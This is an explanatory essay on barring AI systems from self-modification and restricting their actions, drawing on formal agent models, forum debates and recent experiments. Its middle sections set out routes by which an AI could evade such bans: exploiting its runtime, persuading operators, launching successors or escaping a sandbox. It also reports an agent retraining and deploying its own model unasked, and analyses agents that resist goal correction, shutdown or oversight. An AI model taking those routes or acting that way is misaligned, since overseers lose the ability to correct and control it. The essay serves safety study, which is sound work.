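# Restricting what an AI may do in the world when it may not modify itself: usefulness against safety

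## What does it mean to bar an AI from changing itself or from acting on the world?

Two restrictions recur in proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. A self-modification ban is a rule or technical barrier that stops an AI from changing its own code, learned parameters or goals, and so from changing how it will make later choices. An action restriction limits which external actions an AI takes, how many it takes, or how large their effects are. An external action is anything the AI does that affects the world outside its own computation. Controlling a robot and transferring money are external actions, and so is a chatbot sending a person a sentence, because the person may act on it.

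The two restrictions address different risks. Developers test an AI before they rely on it, and a ban on self-modification matters because the results are a guide to later behaviour only if the program stays the same. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe how a highly intelligent system might also escape its designers' control by swapping its goal for one that is trivially easy to achieve. A restriction on actions is meant for the case where the program was bad from the start and the tests missed it. Engineers already use a mild form called sandboxing, such as limiting a system's internet access or file permissions so that people can oversee it more easily (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

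Both restrictions may make an AI less useful, meaning that it can achieve less of what its users want than an unrestricted AI could. An AI that cannot improve itself may stay weaker than one that can, and when an AI cannot act on the world, someone else has to act instead.

### An action in two parts

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. In the textbook model, it takes turns with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns a percept, which is whatever the agent observes next. The record of actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy is the rule that chooses the next action based on that history. In this model, actions affect only the environment and cannot change the policy. Everitt and colleagues call that unrealistic for a machine that is itself part of the world it acts on.

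Their repair is to make every action a pair. One half is a world action, such as a move in a chess game, and the other names the program that will choose the next action. At step one, program p₁ picks the pair (w₁, p₂), and the environment responds to w₁ with a percept. At step two, p₂ picks (w₂, p₃), and so on. An agent that leaves itself alone names its current program again every time. In a variant that covers changes of goal, the second half of the pair names a utility function, a formula that scores how good a history is, and the agent then pursues whatever that formula scores highly.

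At every step, an agent chooses a pair consisting of a world action and a program it can name. A self-modification ban leaves only one program to choose, which, as Everitt and colleagues note, brings back the textbook agent. An action restriction reduces the number of world actions. If an agent has ten world actions and can name a thousand programs, it has 10,000 pairs to choose from at every step. The ban would leave it ten pairs, while a restriction to two world actions would leave it 2,000.

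Learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy is a rule that takes the whole history as input and chooses an action. A program that uses Q-learning, a standard method for improving estimates of how good each move is, plays differently after a thousand games than after one because its history has grown, but it still follows the same policy. A ban on self-modification can therefore leave an AI free to learn from experience while forbidding it to choose a different policy.

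The clean split between an agent changing itself and acting on the world is an idealisation, and the paper's own examples don't fit it neatly. In one, a humanoid robot plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and in another, a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. Plugging in a cable and driving are ordinarily actions on the world, yet here both change the program that acts next. The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and the rover presumably does not.

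### The four combinations

An AI's makers can impose either restriction, both or neither.

| May it change itself? | May it act freely on the world? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A coding agent with internet access that may retrain the model it runs on |
| No | Yes | A customer-service agent that alters bank accounts, while its model and code stay as the bank installed them |
| Yes | No | A program that rewrites itself overnight on a computer with no network connection |
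| No | No | An unchanging translation program that takes in text, returns text and can do nothing else |

Something close to the coding agent already exists. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent had a routine software-maintenance task. Without being instructed to train anything, the agent further trained the model that powered both the application and future instances of the agent, then deployed the new version.

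The bank's agent is a more ordinary version of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls a known-algorithm non-self-improving agent. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a powerful AI that is built from algorithms its makers understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its power might come from scale, for instance from running on a very large computing cluster.

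The experimental loop that Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues built in *SIA* (2026) is the nearest working case of a program that rewrites itself in isolation. One language model reads another's logs, then rewrites the code around that second model or retrains it. The agent being improved runs in a sandbox where it can read its dataset and write to one working directory. The model that makes the changes is a separate program from the agent it changes, so this is self-modification only if the whole loop counts as the AI.

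The translation program still has an output channel, the route by which anything an AI produces reaches the outside. It needs one because if an AI could take no external actions at all, nobody could read a theorem it proved. Serious proposals therefore narrow the channel without closing it. For example, an oracle may only answer questions, and a tool AI works out and displays options but leaves every action to people.

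### What "itself" means for a language model

For present-day language models, "itself" is harder to define than the notation suggests. The core of such a system is its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network responds to an input. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model consists of these weights and the network's architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. The paper treats the capacity to act as part of the system. In a game-playing AI, for example, the model produces a probability for each move and the surrounding software makes the move. An operator can therefore restrict a language model's actions by removing a tool, without changing the model's weights.

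Scaffolding is the ordinary code, prompts, tools and stored notes that turn a model into an agent. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that serves simulated bank customers. Its weights are frozen, meaning that use does not change them. The scaffolding lets it search roughly 700 policy documents, read and write a database, and keep a memory. After each conversation, the agent writes a short rule for next time. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate with the model Mistral Large was 2.6 times that of the same model without the memory.

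Whether that agent modified itself depends on what counts as self-modification. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) ranks changes to an agent from shallow to deep, starting with tools, skills and memory, then the code that organises the agent's work, and finally the weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) counts lasting changes to an agent's instructions and memory as part of its evolution. In the two-part model, though, notes about past conversations look like part of the history, so an agent that reads them back is still following the same policy. A ban on changes to code, weights and goals would still allow such notes. That choice is defensible but not obvious, since a note that sets out a new procedure can change behaviour as much as a new line of code.

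The technology does not require frozen weights. Operators keep them fixed largely because every update costs money and, as Tablan and colleagues point out, requires new evaluation and safety checks. In November 2026 a team under Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. The model worked out what was going wrong on mathematics problems and edited its weights directly. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that its score rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on the work, reports that the team also had the model repair a deliberately broken version of itself.

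An AI may also build, or help to build, a successor, which is a separate AI that takes over some or all of its work. When Anthropic trains a new version of its model Claude, the old version's weights don't change, though the old version may have done much of the work of building the new one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company was adding to its codebase, while people still chose most of the goals.

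Read literally, a self-modification ban permits all of this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that he saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. If he is right, a ban that covers only an AI's own code covers little. A reply on the same page draws the important line at the point where AI-made changes leave people unable to understand the algorithm. By that test, ordinary training is harmless because it adjusts a network without making the method obscure. Neither comment settles where a legal or technical rule should draw the line, which matters a good deal for how much usefulness a ban would sacrifice.

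### The trade-off

Removing options can never improve the best result available, because every action that remains was already available before. A perfectly directed system, one that always picks what is best for its users, would avoid the harmful options anyway, so restricting it can only leave its results the same or make them worse.

Real systems choose actions using an imperfect proxy for what their users want, so giving them fewer options can lead to a better outcome. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and earns a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, one string resets the agent's utility function to a formula that always returns the maximum score. Some kinds of agent would type the string and stop trying to win. Removing the string from the permitted inputs would make such an agent win games to get its reward,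 and would take nothing away from an agent that perfectly pursued what its users want.

An example with invented numbers shows how the balance can tip. A broad system, free to do many things, yields 100 if it works and −1,000 if it fails. A narrow one yields 40 if it works and −50 if it fails. Let both fail with the same probability p. The expected results are then:

- broad: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
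- narrow: 40(1 − p) − 50p = 40 − 90p

The two systems have equal expected value when 1,010p = 60, or when p is about 5.9%. At a 2% chance of failure, the broad system's expected value is 78 and the narrow system's is about 38. At 10%, the broad system has an expected loss of 10, while the narrow system still has an expected gain of 31. The break-even point depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If the broad system's failure means a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the narrow system is better once the chance of failure exceeds about 0.6%.

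A restriction may also make failure more or less likely, but with these numbers nearly all the benefit comes from the cap on the damage. If the restriction made the narrow system perfectly reliable, with a guaranteed yield of 40, the broad system would still be better as long as it failed less than about 5.5% of the time, so the threshold would hardly move. If the restriction instead made failure more common, perhaps because the narrow system cannot repair its own bugs, the narrow system could fail up to 55% of the time and still do better than a broad system that fails 10% of the time.

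That result depends heavily on the cap. If the failure rates are equal again, but the restriction gives way in half of the narrow system's failures and causes the full loss of 1,000, the break-even point rises from 5.9% to about 11%. If the restriction gives way in nine failures out of ten, the break-even point rises to about 39%. If it gives way every time, the narrow system has no advantage at any failure rate below 100%, and its users have given up 60 points of benefit without reducing the loss.

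A self-modification ban might fail in this way. In *Why should an AI have to self-modify in order to be super-intelligent?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor proposed a ban in almost the same terms as the two-part model, under which the part of the AI that makes decisions would never receive an option that involves changing the AI's code. The same contributor conceded that an AI with access to the outside could find another computer and upload new code to it, and that this "would amount to self-modification". In the notation above, the ban reduces P to one program, but W still contains a way to run another. Can a self-modification ban hold while the AI remains free to act on the world? How much would the ban and an action restriction each reduce the AI's usefulness?

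## Can an AI that cannot edit its own code get the same result by acting on the world?

An AI that cannot edit its own code can often get much the same result by acting on the world, if it is capable enough and its makers leave it a way to do so. The classic argument is in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A more efficient algorithm helps with almost any goal for as long as the system runs, so Omohundro expected advanced goal-seeking systems to look for such improvements and to treat a ban on self-modification as an obstacle to overcome.

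He considered two kinds of ban. Makers might put a barrier around the program, for instance by locking up the hardware and denying the program access to its machine code, the instructions the processor runs. Or they might shape its goals so that it had a "revulsion" to changing that code. The barrier leaves the system's incentive to change its code in place, so a capable system looks for a flaw in the barrier or for a person who will remove it. The revulsion applies only to changing the code, and the system can get the same benefit through other acts.

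### Six routes around the ban

Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example when he presented the paper (he published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). Suppose a chess program has the goal of winning games and may not edit its own code, but has an internet connection and some money. The table applies the paper's six routes to this program.

| Route | What the chess program does | What would close the route |
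|---|---|---|
| Altering the runtime | Exploits a flaw in the software that executes it, and changes how that software carries out its instructions | Isolation that withstands attack, with no access to anything outside its own working memory |
| Persuading an operator | Sends an engineer a plausible reason to install a patch | No free-form messages to anyone who can change the system |
| Building an improved version of itself | Writes a stronger chess program and starts it on a rented server | No means of starting new programs or renting computers |
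| Using external assistants | Goes on playing, but sends hard positions to a helper program that it wrote | No calls to programs that its makers have not approved |
| Hiring others | Pays a software firm to write the stronger program | No money and no contact with outsiders |
| Running a changeable layer on fixed code | Stores instructions for playing chess in its memory, follows them, and revises them | A limit on what it may store and follow; limits on external actions do not help |

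The rented server shows that an AI can obey a ban on self-modification and still get the result the ban was meant to prevent. In the two-part model, each action consists of a world action and a choice of which program acts next. The original program, p₁, chooses itself at every step, but its world actions include sending the board position to the stronger program, q. The next percept contains q's move, and p₁ plays it, so q chooses every move from then on. Apart from a short delay, the games are the same as if p₁ had overwritten itself with q.

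Ordinary security measures can partly close the routes that rely on other machines. Persuasion is harder to stop, because a useful AI has to tell somebody something. Vincent Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), describes a sandboxed AI that can exchange only text messages with people. However strong the sandbox, the AI could use those messages to convince someone to change its computing environment. Conitzer also considers a stricter arrangement, in which people run the AI in complete isolation, shut it down, and only then look at its work. Even that work might contain something designed to trick them into restarting the AI outside the sandbox. Separating the people who read the output from those who can alter the system would make persuasion harder, though still possible, because the AI's argument would have to remain convincing when someone else passed it on.

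The changeable layer needs no external action. It works like the formulas in a spreadsheet, which determine what the program computes without changing its code. In theory, such a layer can express any program. A universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a programmable computer, has a fixed table of rules, yet it can read the rules of any other Turing machine from its tape and reproduce that machine's behaviour.

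In practice the layer may be slow. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is there a recursive self-improvement hierarchy* measures this with an "emulation penalty", which is how many times slower a program runs when an AI emulates it than when the machine runs it directly. The contributor roughly estimates that the penalty is at most 1 for an AI that can write and run machine-level code, 10 to 100 for one that can use only a higher-level language, and billions for one that must calculate on an external paper tape. At a penalty of a billion, one second of computation takes about 32 years. A penalty of 100 is a much weaker barrier, because a new method that needs a thousandth of the steps would still run ten times faster than the old method run directly.

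### Could fixed code be flexible enough?

Contributors to LessWrong debated whether a better design could avoid these problems. One proposed an AI whose code never changes but which can add to a database of useful reasoning methods. The database would accept a method such as "estimate the probability of P and, if it is at least 90%, estimate the probability of Q given P", but not "set the probability of P to 0". A more detailed scheme splits the AI into a thinking algorithm, a decision algorithm and a store of beliefs. Only the beliefs can change, so the AI's goal, which is part of the decision algorithm, cannot be rewritten. The contributor who described this scheme saw a gap in it, because a goal makes sense only in terms of certain beliefs. If an AI has the goal of keeping patients healthy and its beliefs about who counts as a patient change, the same code leads to different behaviour.

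The database proposal set a demanding standard by requiring that the AI be unable to edit its source code at will and also unable to make its behaviour identical to that of an arbitrary program. The chess program that relays another program's moves meets only the first requirement.

One participant replied that a sufficiently powerful AI could write a completely different program, run it and turn itself off. Another pointed out that the AI would not need to turn itself off, since it could simulate the new program and commit to doing whatever that program would do.

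The proposer answered by comparing the AI to a web page, which cannot rewrite the browser that displays it. Letting the page start other programs on the computer would give it a privilege it doesn't need. A page that can only calculate could still imitate a browser inside its own window, but the real browser would stay unchanged and the user could tell the two apart. Others doubted that users could tell the difference, because web pages already persuade people to install programs and phishing succeeds with much cruder imitations. The proposer suggested training researchers to recognise the AI's output, or even not to look at it at all. Somebody then asked what use the program would be if nobody looked at its output.

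The proposer answered by distinguishing outputs that the AI chooses from outputs that the surrounding program reads directly from its beliefs. Suppose a researcher asks how likely the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, is to be true. The program could look up the probability in the AI's store of beliefs and print it. The AI would not compose the answer, so it would have no opportunity to lie. A critic objected that an AI that controls its memory controls its beliefs. The proposer accepted that the AI would need tight limits on what it could do to itself, probably including a ban on deleting memories at will.

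This is probably the most practical idea in the exchange, because it is hard to persuade anyone with a single number. But it depends on a store of beliefs that people can query. A neural network has no labelled entry for each belief, so someone would first have to work out how to find the number among its weights and internal signals.

Another contributor argued that the database would amount to a full programming language, because an AI that learns as people do must write code that it later uses for thinking. The AI's makers would then have to show that each fragment of code is safe in combination with every other fragment the AI will ever write. On this view, forbidding an AI to modify its goals is just another way of saying "put the AI in a box".

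The proposer suggested filtering out bad additions the way a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and thought that programmers had already built sandboxes from which code cannot escape. The reply was that convincing a human to edit the file that sets its permissions could be a good way for an AI to escape, though no program written in Java, a language known for its sandbox, had ever done this. A proof checker works because logic has exact rules for a valid step, but nobody in the exchange supplied a rule that would sort every possible reasoning method into safe and unsafe.

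A separate thread was about delegation by an AI whose code permanently tells it to rate the alternatives and take the one with the highest rating. The proposer of this design argued that the AI could not just hand its work to a new AI, because it would have to ensure that the new AI's choice always got the highest rating. A critic replied that the AI would then be unable to learn to trust a process that had worked well in the past, which would severely limit its intelligence. The proposer agreed and suggested a weaker version, in which the fixed AI may hand control to a sub-AI but automatically checks the sub-AI's behaviour and cannot switch the checks off. In the same comment, the proposer admitted that the idea was starting to feel like "a pipe dream".

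Another participant argued that a fixed AI would be hardly better than a person at checking a self-modifying one, because nobody can really tell whether something smarter than themselves is behaving correctly. This claim is too broad, since a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. But no comparable test exists for a business strategy or a diplomatic message, and a general AI would be valuable largely for such work.

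### The calculator problem

Yudkowsky's known-algorithm non-self-improving agent, or KANSI, faces the same difficulty. Arbital describes a hypothetical one that can work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is trying to solve. Many safety problems would be much simpler with such an AI, but intending to build one does not ensure that it will remain non-self-improving.

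People cannot rewrite the parts of their brains that do arithmetic, so they made calculators out of the materials around them. A KANSI agent might likewise build a substitute for its own thinking if the way it thinks is very different from the way it would prefer to think. Constant supervision might catch most attempts, but some could slip through. Arbital suggests studying how to keep that difference small, which would weaken the agent's reason to look for a substitute. The calculator example also suggests that the workaround needs less ability than one might expect, since someone who has no idea how to design a better brain can still build a calculator.

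Paul Christiano objected that self-modification is not meaningfully distinct from AI systems designing AI, and he based this objection on a picture of gradual change. Researchers already use powerful software to develop AI. He expected these tools to improve until human involvement no longer helps, and thought they could leave people with either more or less control over the resulting systems. The danger he saw was that AI tools could be very good at designing capable systems but much worse at helping people control them. That danger does not depend on whether a tool modifies itself.

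Christiano also considered an AI that designs another AI without permission. He argued that the first AI would already be doing things its makers do not want, so they would have lost control before the second one existed. The second AI would matter only if progress were so fast that a system created inside a cautious project could overtake the project.

Yudkowsky replied that this was the kind of scenario he worried about. He expected AI-made algorithms to add capability while helping "not at all" with control. One of his examples was Eurisko, a program that achieved some self-improvement while its human creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control. In his view, a KANSI approach makes sense if an organisation can reach advanced AI by running known algorithms on a lot of computing power, because its staff could then still monitor what the system is thinking.

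Christiano remained unconvinced. He granted that work on control could be held back because researchers may be able to judge it only by consulting a person, whereas they can test an AI design by running it. But he did not think this meant AI would be no help with control. He argued that if people can control one year's AI systems, having those systems help design the next year's does not make control significantly harder.

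Christiano has the stronger case on whether a ban on editing code can work by itself, because building a successor can give an AI nearly everything that editing itself would. Yudkowsky's test, whether people still understand the algorithm, survives this objection because it applies as readily to a successor as to an edited original. But enforcing the test means restricting the AI's actions, since people must control which systems it may help build. Knowing the algorithm also may not be enough for the monitoring Yudkowsky had in mind. With language models, people understand the training procedure far better than the network it produces.

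### Where the agent ends and the world begins

These disputes are hard to settle partly because a real AI is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can treat himself as an unchanging atom because he does not exist inside the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else in it.

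Much of the standard theory describes agents like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, weighs all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. A ban on self-modification is an attempt to make that assumption true of a physical machine.

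It is hard to say what the ban should cover for an agent like Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant count tools, successors and ordinary learning among the ways such an agent can improve itself. They see no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same over time. The environment may also contain copies of the agent, and protecting one file on one computer does not prevent changes to a copy on another. If the ban instead protects everything that computes on the AI's behalf, it also covers calculators, search engines and hired programmers, and so restricts external actions.

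An AI can still be isolated from its own code to a useful degree. A bank's customers and its computers share the same physical world, yet customers cannot normally rewrite the bank's software by typing into its website. In their model, Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate an agent's power by letting it make any change to itself at any time. A real AI has to find a way to make each change, and its makers can restrict the ways available to it.

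### What the argument needs

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". The arguments establish that workarounds exist, but to use one, an AI also needs a motive, enough ability and a route that its makers have left open. The motive is in dispute. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume.

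These routes require very different abilities. Writing a small helper program takes ordinary programming skill, while designing a successor that is better at everything takes research. Breaking out of a well-built runtime requires skill at finding security flaws, and persuading an engineer requires knowing what the engineer will believe. An AI may therefore be able to use helper programs long before it can replace itself, and a test for full self-replacement alone would miss these early cases.

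Omohundro said in his talk that there are "a million ways to get around constraints", and called the attempt to prevent self-improvement hopeless. His paper is a little more guarded, and makes an exception for internal restrictions that their makers formulate extremely carefully. The number of routes makes the makers' job harder. If, for illustration, they have a 95% chance of closing each of the six routes, independently of the others, they have about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of closing all six and a 26% chance of leaving at least one open. If the chance of closing each route is 99%, the chance of leaving at least one open falls to about 6%.

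Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because one security flaw may open several routes, and one measure, such as removing the network connection, may close several. The calculation also covers only the routes the makers thought of. But a gap does no harm if the AI lacks the motive or the skill to use it.

### A language model with frozen weights

The argument applies quite directly to language models, whose operators usually freeze the weights but let other parts of the system change. The weights correspond to Omohundro's fixed code, and an agent's notes are the closest equivalent to his changeable layer. The notes contain instructions for the model to follow, like the rules that Tablan and colleagues' customer-service agent wrote for itself.

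Notes can do less than new weights. They take up room in the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once, and they help only if the frozen model responds to them as intended. A note telling a model to use a calculator may fix its errors in multiplying long numbers, but one telling it to multiply them correctly without a calculator may have no effect. An operator can prevent the model from changing its behavior through notes by erasing them between tasks, or limit such changes by having a person approve each note.

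Scaffolding is code, so editing it breaks a ban that covers the whole system, but not one that covers only the model. File permissions can protect the original scaffolding, but an agent that may also create and run files can write a modified copy in another folder and run that instead. The operator then has to control which programs the agent may start, and a coding agent needs to start programs for much of its ordinary work.

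Freezing an AI's weights offers the least protection against a successor, because the successor has its own weights. If an agent trains and deploys the new model itself, as in Irregular's experiments, an operator can withhold permission for both steps. Withholding permission does little when an AI writes training code that people run themselves. The AI would then be working through those people, who may not know they are helping it get around a restriction, if it is trying to do so at all.

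A company can still restrict the help its model gives. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic described safeguards in its model Fable 5 and justified them by citing recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The safeguards make the model less effective without the user being told. Their methods include altering the prompt, adjusting the network's internal signals and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison disliked the secrecy, which prevents researchers from distinguishing a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

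## Would an AI want to change itself if it could?

An AI with no reason to change itself is much easier to keep unchanged than one looking for a way around the rule. Everitt and colleagues expect makers to struggle to stop a highly intelligent agent from discovering how to modify itself, so they look for agents that do not want to modify themselves.

Omohundro expected goal-seeking systems to want to improve their algorithms but keep their goals, because a system is more likely to reach its goal if its future self still pursues it. Everitt and colleagues stated the claim about goals mathematically and found that it holds for only one of the three designs they studied.

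### Three ways to judge the future

One model of self-modification allows two kinds of change. Policy modification replaces the program that chooses the agent's next action, and utility modification replaces its utility function. The two overlap almost entirely, because for any behaviour there is some utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour.

At every step the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1, and it discounts future utility by a factor γ (gamma) per step. If γ is 0.9, a utility of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The agent's total discounted utility from any point onwards is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this example.

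To compare plans that include changes to itself, an agent needs a utility function to score the future and a prediction of which program will make its choices. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as though its present program will keep making the choices even if it changes that program. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the changed program will make the choices.

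The chess agent that can reset its utility function to a constant 1 by typing one string shows the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good play earns an average of 0.5 a step, for a total of 5. After the reset, every move looks equally good to the agent, so it plays carelessly and earns 0.1 a step, for a total of 1. Counting from the step after the change, the three agents compare their options as follows.

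| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of resetting its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Resets its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent's choice does not depend on these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that resetting the goal always achieves the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ), so no way of playing chess can do better. After the reset, the agent might care only about surviving and about stopping anyone from restoring the old goal, which could make it hard to switch off. Or it might be indifferent to being switched off. The paper does not settle which would happen.

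An ignorant agent has no wish to modify itself and no reason to avoid it, so it may ruin its own program by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers assumed, as in the textbook model, that actions can never affect the agent.

### Why a realistic agent keeps its goal

The paper's main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first program chooses optimally, every program the agent later adopts also chooses optimally, judged by the original utility function. The agent may still edit itself, but no edit makes the expected result worse by that standard.

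The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current program picks the best available option according to the original utility function. One of its options is to hand over to a program that would choose badly after some possible percept. Because the agent gives every percept at least a small probability, this option has a lower expected value than making the same move and handing over to the original program. The current program will therefore not take it, so the next program must also choose well. Since the first program chooses optimally by assumption, the same reasoning covers every later step.

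Hibbard had earlier shown that at least one optimal agent never modifies itself, but this is true even among ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties, but only in situations that the agent reaches through its own choices. A later version of the agent's program may therefore contain terrible instructions for a situation it will never reach.

The most important assumption is modification independence. The agent's utility function and its beliefs about what the world will do next may depend on past moves and percepts, but not on which changes the agent has made to itself. A chess opponent who could read the agent's code and play differently against different programs would break this assumption. So would a blackmailer who could inspect the agent's goals, because the agent might then gain by adopting a goal that makes giving in unattractive.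 The theorem also requires an agent that chooses perfectly and knows what each change will do.

In this model, a perfect realistic agent can do equally well without ever modifying itself, so a ban on self-modification does not reduce its performance. Real systems could gain from modifying themselves largely because they have limited time and memory, and the model leaves those limits out.

A realistic agent protects whatever goal it starts with, even a mistaken one. If its makers find an error in its utility function and try to fix it, the agent will resist, because the corrected function is worse by the standard of its current one. Everitt and colleagues give two more examples. Makers may want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, but a realistic agent would want to make itself stop learning. Makers may also have the agent occasionally try unfamiliar actions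 so that it does not get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. This exploration typically lowers expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

A ban on self-modification is useful in the last two cases because it stops the agent from removing a routine for learning or exploring. The danger also applies to imperfect agents. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how an agent that can edit the way it learns, or the rule by which it accepts edits, can maintain its short-term performance while later corrections become less effective.

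The theorem does not cover tampering with the outside world. A realistic chess agent will not reset its utility function, but it may rewrite the chessboard program so that every move earns a reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna on designs that remove the incentive to tamper with rewards. It also applies the same reasoning to enforcement. If the people who enforce a rule block an agent from reaching its goal, the agent has an incentive to interfere with the enforcement.

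### What small errors do to an agent that can modify itself

No real system always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study slightly imperfect agents. Its main case is an agent that chooses slightly wrongly, so that its choices, judged from the first step, are worth at most ε (epsilon, a small number) less than the best possible.

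Suppose that the program in charge at step t is so poor that it loses an amount δ from then on, compared with the first program. Seen from step one, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent stays within its tolerance as long as the shrunken loss is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). Since nobody can lose more than the agent could have earned, the worst-case loss is

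min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.01 at step 1, passes 0.1 at step 23 and 1 at step 45, and reaches the ceiling of 10 at step 67. At that point, the agent may lose everything it could have earned from then on.

A very simple agent can modify itself badly. It has two buttons, one worth 1 per press and the other worth 0, and after each press it replaces its program with the next in a numbered series. The first 66 programs press the good button, and all the later ones press the worthless one. With rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the loss measured from the start is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or just under 0.01, so the agent counts as nearly perfect even though anyone relying on it gets nothing from step 67 on.

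Choosing more carefully delays the decline but does not prevent it. If ε is ten times smaller, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 89 instead of step 67. Looking further ahead delays the decline longer. With ε still at 0.01 but γ = 0.99, the bound reaches its ceiling, now 100, at step 918.

The loss never exceeds ε under the agent's own discounting. The decline matters to people who care about later steps more than the agent does, which is probably the usual situation. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may make an agent discount the future because planning far ahead takes too much computation, even though they care about the long-term result.

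Errors in what an agent knows have different effects. Tětek and colleagues consider two agents that choose perfectly. One has a utility function that is wrong by up to ε at each step, and the other has probabilities for the next percept that are wrong by up to ε. The table compares the worst cases for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

| Kind of error | Worst-case loss | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
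|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong choices | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong goal | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

An agent with a slightly wrong goal or slightly wrong beliefs still chooses perfectly by its own standards. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues therefore applies to it, and its later programs are no worse by those standards than its first. The bound for such an agent starts higher and stays constant, so it is reassuring only if the error is small. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.5 at each step, the bound is 10 from the beginning.

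For an agent that chooses imperfectly, a ban can be valuable even if its makers gave it exactly the right goal. Tětek and colleagues put the loss at no more than ε when such an agent cannot modify itself, but this holds only if its fixed program is nearly optimal in every situation it could get into. A ban can only preserve this near-optimality in a program that already has it. Without this property, a fixed program could contain an instruction to switch buttons at step 67 and still look just as good as the numbered series when judged from the start. A test of the first 50 steps would not reveal the switch, whether or not the agent can modify itself.

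The bound describes a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will do this badly. Their model also has no people who notice the decline and step in.

### Could makers check each change instead?

Makers might prefer to allow changes that pass a check. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every change that improves the system and reject every change that doesn't. The proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it.

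One response is to require a mathematical proof that the change helps. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, makes only changes it has proved beneficial. Such a check never approves a harmful change if the proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many good ones.

In practice, developers run tests with a time limit, and updates can pass these tests while making a program steadily worse. For example, a program might solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly to score any points. Each update lets it solve one task quickly but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Its measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and its true score has fallen from 10 to 5, although every update passed the test. This can happen without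 anyone cheating. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test now and then with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. Their impossibility theorems do not apply to a check that consults a person.

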